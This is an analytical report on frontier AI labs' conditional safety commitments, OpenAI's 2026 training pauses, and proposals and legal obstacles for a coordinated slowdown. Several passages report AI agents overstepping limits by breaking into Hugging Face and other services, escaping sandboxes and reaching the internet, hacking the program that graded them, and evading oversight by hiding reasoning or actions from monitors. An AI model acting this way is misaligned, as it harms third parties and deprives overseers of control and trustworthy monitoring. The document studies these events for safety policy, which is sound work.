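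The commitments that involve a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold effective scale-up, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold one. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a steady overall pace does not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

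On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

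METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation published five days before the filing, found it plausible that Anthropic's older models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed, however, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic itself judges when it has met the threshold, whether it is ahead of its rivals, and how careful they are.

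### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In announcing the change, OpenAI said it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that several people criticised the clause, including Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the 2023 pause letter.

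OpenAI starts from a fixed standard and can lower it only after establishing that a rival has been careless. Anthropic must delay only if it establishes that its rivals are careful or far behind. If neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, while Anthropic is free to continue.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak. Suppose two companies block 95% of attempts to misuse their models, and a third releases a similar model that blocks 20%. The first two could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the third.

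The condition about overall risk is stronger, but its strength depends on the kind of danger. Criminals can choose the least protected model, so once a poorly protected one is available, another company adds little risk by loosening its own protections. A system with unintended aims, however, adds its own chance of disaster regardless of what other systems exist. In the earlier example of five developers, total risk rises by about five percentage points if the one careful developer stops holding back. If OpenAI applied the condition strictly, it could therefore seldom use the clause to loosen safeguards against a system's own misbehaviour.

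In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

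OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes already in force for training and testing inside the company. Staff must isolate code written by models more strictly. They must also monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations when these involve tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

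OpenAI attached no condition about rivals to the new rules or to the training pauses it announced alongside them. That makes sense, because if OpenAI's model breaks into another company during a test, the harm is the same however careless its competitors are. But the announcement did not mention the adjustment clause. On 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical threshold, the company was still applying the framework and linking to its April 2025 update. The August announcement therefore added safeguards but left in place the clause that allows OpenAI to loosen others.

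### Google DeepMind's appeal to the industry

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first in May 2024 and the latest, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It recommends a degree of security for each level, according to the outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

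When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it called security a collective-action problem, because one developer's measures do society much less good if the rest of the field does not adopt them. Before version 3, DeepMind also stated that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it still argues that certain measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, but it no longer follows this argument with an explicit statement that its own adoption might depend on theirs.

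DeepMind made its wording less dependent on what rivals do a few months before Anthropic made its own more so. However, a rival cannot learn from DeepMind's newer passage how DeepMind would respond to a careless release.

DeepMind's argument applies well to theft when several developers have equally capable models, because a thief can target whichever developer protects its weights least. It applies less well when one developer is far ahead, because good security at that developer keeps thieves from getting its model's capabilities even if every other company is careless.

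### Anthropic's offer to stop if others do

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an Anthropic Institute paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development to let society and alignment research keep up.

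Anthropic's paper, as quoted by Fortune (2026), said a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so.

This proposal goes further than the appendix on competitors because it concerns a halt, not just a comparison of safeguards. But it does not require Anthropic to go first. It is also vague about how many labs have to stop and what would count as proof, so Anthropic could decide that a partial slowdown by its rivals was not enough. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the proposal as an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

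Outsiders also questioned Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. A suspicious rival would notice the timing, though it does not show that the offer was insincere.

Dario Amodei made the offer harder to interpret in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise depends only on what Anthropic believes, not on what rivals do.

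### Does a lone promise hand over the frontier?

Anthropic defended dropping its 2023 promise by arguing that a company that pauses does not stop the others, and that it loses influence it could have used to make the industry safer. In November 2026, OpenAI similarly argued that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh's model supports Anthropic's first argument when the leader is not far enough ahead for safety to catch up during the pause.

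Amodei gives an example from hiring of how a leading company can influence others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Other leading companies also published safety policies after Anthropic published its first. But if a good example is so effective, Anthropic would probably set a better one by keeping a difficult promise than by making a recommendation it does not commit to following.

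Amodei acknowledges that staying in front also has a drawback, since a leading company speeds up the whole field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for slower progress. Anthropic had anticipated this complaint in September, when it published figures on its own development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it would expect those figures to shift if there were coordination on pacing.

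Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), opposes a slowdown but thinks a leading company that really wanted one could do more alone. It could stop using its best model for frontier research while giving everyone else access to it. Howard says the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That would last only until a competitor used the model to build a better one, so the proposal would spread power more reliably than it would slow progress.

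The weakest point in Anthropic's case is the timing. By its own account, no careless rival had yet taken advantage of a careful company's pause when it gave up its general commitment and kept narrower ones. It could have kept the general commitment and reserved the right to withdraw it once that happened, which is closer to what OpenAI had done ten months earlier.

### Does an escape clause empty the promise?

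The opposite objection is that an escape clause releases a company from its promise to be careful when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is when the promise is most needed. On this view, a company needs no such promise while its rivals are careful too.

The objection is largely right about Anthropic's appendix, which then requires the company to give an explanation and obtain approval, but not to delay. It is only partly right about OpenAI's clause, because if OpenAI loosened its safeguards, it would have to admit this publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Both companies would mostly judge themselves, though Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted.

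But the objection holds only if an unconditional promise would have lasted. Anthropic's lasted 29 months, until the company rewrote its policy. Removing the conditions from a promise does not make it much firmer if the company can still withdraw it. Legal duties are harder to escape, because a company cannot drop them when a rival ignores them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

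Unlike an unconditional promise, a conditional one can reward a rival for restraint, but only if the rival knows that its own conduct will make a difference. Under Anthropic's appendix, a competitor that adopts a significantly better safeguard can expect Anthropic to make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is similar or lower. Anthropic makes the stronger promise, to delay until it has caught up, only if every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model is careful, so one reckless company removes that reward for all the others.

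How a company acts when it stands to lose by holding back is better evidence than either kind of promise. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much. They might react differently to an open-ended halt in training while competitors carried on.

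## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI halted part of its most advanced training twice in 2026, regardless of what its competitors did. Both halts were short, but they show a leading developer pausing alone, and enough has happened since to estimate roughly what OpenAI lost by pausing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the service that runs its training jobs, then restores it with restrictions |
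| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra, then unreleased, because of its possible cyberattack capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week halt, already over, and a continuing hold on its largest planned run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains internet access it was not meant to have |
| 26 September | The Associated Press reports a second pause |
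| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI describes the changes it made |

### The halt announced in August

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training jobs.

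On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It gave no exact dates, but the halt fell between 20 July and the announcement. The company was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it was not pausing all research, training or products.

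OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and monitor more of its models' activity. Staff reviewed each suspended research job to decide whether it could safely restart. Many jobs involving Astra couldn't restart until they had been moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A company can choose which research to restart first, which partly addresses the worry that a slowdown also holds back safety research.

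An ordinary research job could resume once it met the new security requirements. Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to see how smaller models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as intended and accept human oversight. It published no test result or threshold for deciding whether the run could start.

### The September pause

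The second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. But the pause became public just after OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt training only hours after this disclosure.

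Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted at most 11 days if OpenAI stopped on the day of the incident, and about six if it stopped when it made the announcement. The pause seems to have also covered internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, because KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes OpenAI as resuming both that and reinforcement learning. Losing internal use could greatly reduce the work OpenAI gets done, since by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers worked, although the researchers could presumably fall back on older models.

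During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and that OpenAI barred its most advanced models from internet access in training. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February but released a new version only after OpenAI told them of the danger. Everyone who installs the new version is safer, including OpenAI's competitors.

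OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. On 28 September, while training was still on hold, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power companies also prepare, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it described full safety cases as something to work towards, and was still writing the framework for them. The guidelines therefore gave outsiders no firm test that OpenAI had to pass before restarting training three days later.

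### Where the computing power went

A company that stops training one model can use the same chips to train another. After the shutdown on 20 July, OpenAI used far less computing power for reinforcement learning. Most of the Astra-class work that continued until 6 August served to test the new safety and security measures.

In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that other models had previously been allocated almost three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total allocation fell by about 2%.

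The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) says the compute moved rather than stopped. That is true of the August restrictions but not of the July shutdown. Moving compute to less capable models can still reduce risk, because they are less able to break out of their environments. It does much less to slow research, since a company can test ideas on smaller models and apply them to the largest one later. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, although it also had much more computing power than in 2025.

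A pause agreement that named only certain models would have the same weakness. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use the computing power that new controls free up.

### What rivals and outsiders could see

OpenAI alone decided when to pause training, what to include in the pauses and when to resume. It announced the two-week halt after training had restarted, so no competitor could match the halt while it was in force. It published its main account of the September changes three weeks after training had resumed.

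Two outside assessors, METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of part of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, Reuters reported. Their review was separate from the pause, so it could not confirm that training had stopped or that it was safe to resume.

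No rival is known to have halted training in response to either pause. Anthropic and Meta had reason to, since both had reported similar escapes during internal testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded while testing the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

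By the week of OpenAI's second pause, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both called for a slowdown, but the US government was unwilling to impose one. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI's pauses were brief and hard to observe, and OpenAI did not make continuing them conditional on others pausing too. They are therefore weak evidence about how rivals would react to a long, verifiable pause.

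The lack of a response from competitors matters less for the security repairs than for the delay. A competitor that keeps training during a two-week halt cancels much of the delay to frontier development, but OpenAI's training environment is still harder to escape from when work resumes.

### What the pauses cost

The best public measure of OpenAI's position is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the first halt, and it scored 169, the highest of any model at the time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work.

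Anthropic took the record on 9 November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. By this measure, OpenAI led after its first pause and was back at the frontier within seven weeks of the second, so it could evidently pause for a few weeks and remain competitive.

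The scores do not show how far the pauses set OpenAI back, because that depends on how it would have done without them. It might have released GPT-6 Astra earlier or be several points ahead of Anthropic now. The index is also too coarse to detect such short halts. Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, if the two halts had stopped all of OpenAI's progress for 25 days, it would have lost about one point, which could easily go unnoticed when the two companies' scores are roughly tied.

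Some of the setback to OpenAI may not show in the index yet, because the index covers finished models and the largest planned run was meant to help produce a future one. If OpenAI lost months on that run, the effect might not be visible until 2027. Reuters did not report whether the run had restarted along with the other training in October.

The index also leaves out money, staff time and customers. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. The monitoring will use computing power for as long as OpenAI runs it, so even a short pause can leave a company with higher costs than a less careful competitor.

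A long pause would be much harder to survive. At 14 points a year, a company whose progress stopped for six months would fall about seven points behind the trend, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The record rose by five points in the 67 days between those two releases. If it kept rising that fast, the six-month loss would be nearly 14 points. Customers and researchers might also leave, making it harder to catch up. OpenAI's halts were only partial, since it kept selling its products and, at least during the first, continued other research.

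### Safety pauses or repairs?

One could see the pauses as OpenAI giving up progress to protect the public. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) quotes Altman as telling TIME that getting AI safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". A less generous reading is that OpenAI was repairing a dangerous fault in its own facilities, as a chemical company would close a leaking plant.

The second reading is quite plausible, because a company that cared only about profit might well have stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's agents had compromised the infrastructure it depends on for research, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Further break-ins could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. eWeek describes the choice as a trade-off between losing ground commercially and worsening OpenAI's existing trust problems.

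The two readings lead to different expectations about other risks. Suppose a pause sets a company back 10 points and prevents an accident that would set the company back 15 points and everyone else 100. The company gains by pausing, whatever its rivals do. If the accident would set the company back only 5 points, it loses by pausing, even though the public would still be spared 100. A repair in the company's own interest shows that it will act in the first case, but is little evidence of what it would do in the second.

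The conditions for restarting help show whether each pause was more than a repair. A company making a repair would stop the affected work, fix the fault and carry on. The two-week halt and the September pause both fit that description well. The hold on the largest run fits it less well, because OpenAI wanted more evidence about how its models behaved as well as a more secure place to train them. It also applied the hold to a run that had not yet started, while smaller ones continued. This hold is the best evidence that OpenAI accepted a delay for safety beyond the immediate repair.

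Even that evidence is not decisive, since a company also has commercial reasons not to build a model that attacks its customers. Fixing the faults reduced the risk from them whatever OpenAI's motive was, but the motive matters a great deal for predicting whether OpenAI would hold back for a year over a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment.

### How long can labs go on at full speed?

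On 6 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra and two weeks before the second incident, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling here means training AI with more and more computing power.

His argument rests largely on how hard it is to know what a model will do in situations unlike those in its training. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of this, so they have to watch what models do. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company tries to train models on their results without rewarding or penalising the reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it.

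Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down. He thinks researchers may be able to improve the method, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

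This is more worrying than Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the safe level of capability rises steadily however fast firms develop AI. If greater capability weakens the tools researchers use to check for danger, faster development can slow progress on safety as well as outrun it. A pause in scaling would then give researchers time to repair those tools before the next models weaken them further.

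Pachocki also gives reasons not to pause for long. He considers the strongest to be that defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop hostile agents. He adds that past advances in alignment have come with advances in capability. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models could reason in words. But he rejects an all-out race and says the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness.

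The essay contains a unilateral promise that OpenAI will "withhold further scaling as needed". The September pause is consistent with this promise, but Pachocki did not say what evidence would make a halt necessary or how long "much longer" is. Without a date or a measurable limit, a competitor cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise.

He said OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is necessarily the right choice for the field as a whole. The company gives lower priority to other abilities it could improve, such as mathematical research. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objected that he would rather have AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself, and that competitive pressure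 pushes companies the other way. A two-week halt does not remove that pressure, and OpenAI kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Pachocki therefore wants measures that bind OpenAI's competitors too. He proposes turning voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In the meantime, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

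## The plan of American AI companies to slow down together

### The employees' statement of July 2026

Pachocki had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI shut down its training service. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 of them the day after publication, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

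The signatories did not ask anyone to stop. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on the statement, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. He wrote that a pause is like stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing is like not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another person quoted there supported pacing but had no idea how to measure the speed limit. OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating that limit in December.

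The people who signed worked for the companies that would have to slow down, and some ran those companies. Their statement is therefore better evidence of what the industry might accept than the 2023 open letter is. But signing was easy, because it committed no company to anything.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow down. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, it made sense to turn to the government, which can change the payoffs.

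### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned the request into a plan. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for its success and trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

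Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not deceive or hack to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

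His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

| Step | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents | Each company, alone if necessary |
| Democratic coordination | Companies adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democracies, with government support |
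| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | States |

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. A company can take this step alone because it gives up some secrecy and staff time but not speed. Evaluators alone therefore do not slow development, but they make a later agreement easier to keep, because a company that breaks it has less time to race before its rivals find out.

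The second step is different because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delayed its work by a year would probably fall behind several others. If all the companies slowed by the same amount, their order would stay roughly the same.

Amodei thinks companies in democracies can't slow down together indefinitely either. If they delayed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He therefore also wants an agreement between states, though he expects compliance to be hard to verify.

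### Can evaluators be independent?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them, under threat of heavy fines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as Anthropic's engineers, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

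METR's work at Anthropic supports part of this objection. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore cannot check METR's reasoning.

But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published its main conclusions freely, including the awkward one that Anthropic's development had accelerated. A pacing agreement might not need much more disclosure than this, because rivals have to know whether Anthropic is keeping to a limit, and an evaluator could tell them without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

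The companies would also have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic wrote in September that it plans to use several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Several evaluators are harder to influence than one, but Anthropic still chooses them and can end the arrangement. A legal requirement would remove that weakness, and Amodei also wants one.

### Four companies agree in a day

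*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of three competing companies endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. He had signed the 2023 pause letter but had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed working out.

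Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also favoured the plan but that Jensen Huang did not. Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which might sell fewer processors if the race slowed.

The four leaders had endorsed slowing down, but none of the three replies contained a speed, a starting date or a condition that would trigger a slowdown, so nobody could later show that one of these companies had broken its word. Musk and Hassabis did not name anything that SpaceX or Google would do differently.

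OpenAI and Anthropic each took further steps over the next few months, but not the same ones. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Later in September, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and OpenAI paused training after one of its models gained internet access. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators and published figures on how much AI research its own systems performed, how well staff oversaw its agents, and how it divided its computing power. It also went ahead with its stock market listing in November.

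Karpf had predicted this. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. A company with public shareholders may find it harder to give up revenue later. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay in November, so investors do not always punish restraint.

### David Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump administration official, answered the four leaders the same evening. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season ploy. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage, for example to keep out smaller competitors.

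The challenge is a poor test of sincerity if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that prefers a joint slowdown would still race while its rivals did, just as a bluffing company would. Sacks himself was among those warning that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, which is a reason for even a sincere company not to slow down alone.

The test works better for measures that require little sacrifice. A company that won't take even those, while asking for laws that bind everyone, invites suspicion. Both companies have now acted without waiting for a law, and OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But all of their halts and delays so far have lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that it had to fix anyway.

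Karpf objects to the companies setting the pace at all. He argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei published them, and that Anthropic could revise them once they got in its way. A proposal can benefit its author and still reduce risk, so Anthropic's self-interest is weak evidence against slowing down, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to decide how fast is too fast. Karpf points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

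### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Even if AI companies trusted one another completely, the law might not allow them to agree on a slower pace. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output, because customers then get less and pay more, much as they do when companies fix prices. An agreement to train weaker models or release them later could look like an agreement to limit output.

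Antitrust law also covers agreements about the speed of research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled. AI companies' aim of protecting the public may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said that arguments for exempting an industry from competition should be made to Congress.

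A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk under this part of the law. Companies may also lobby the government together for a limit on the speed of AI development, as their employees did in July. Conditional commitments are riskier. A legal analysis in Lawfare notes that in Anthropic's June offer, a market leader publicly said it would halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably did the same.

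In another industry, regulators might treat an offer like Anthropic's as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how they could end a price war. Valassis settled the case. Anthropic's offer concerned safety rather than prices, but both companies publicly told competitors what they would do in return for restraint, which is the information a hesitant player needs in a stag hunt.

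Antitrust law can therefore shift the penalty in the payoff tables from racing to holding back. In the stag hunt, a developer with a restrained rival gains only 1 point by holding back instead of racing. If it expects lawsuits over the agreement to lower its payoff by more than that, it will race even when it is certain that its rival would hold back. Its decision depends more on this expectation than on the law itself. A Lawfare article argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust both discourage AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

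Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Several kinds of protection are possible:

- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. This is quick, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and they can recover three times their losses if they win.
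- Congress can pass an exemption for safety agreements, which would also protect companies from private lawsuits.
- Congress can set the pace itself. The companies would then be obeying a law, and would not need to agree on anything.

The Lawfare article favours clearer protections for cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because executives allowed to discuss how fast to train could easily go on to discuss prices or how to deal with a cheaper new competitor. An exemption that covered only published safety limits and required a government official at the talks would be harder to abuse. The companies would still choose the limits, however, which is what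 Karpf objects to.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. According to Amodei, the White House used it to advocate industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but their presence does not oblige it to slow down. The accord does not seem to have settled even the question of access, since Amodei was asking in November for a law to make embedded evaluators mandatory. He and OpenAI's leaders were also still proposing ways to limit capabilities, which suggests that the accord had not set a limit. So far, the accord looks more like support for Amodei's first step than like the coordinated slowdown in his second.

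### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Parekh summarises what each would require:

| Principle | Requirement | Would it slow a company down? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | Not directly |
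| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who can block releases and internal training | If a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Not directly |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | After each such model |
| Pacing the frontier | Do not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | At each threshold |

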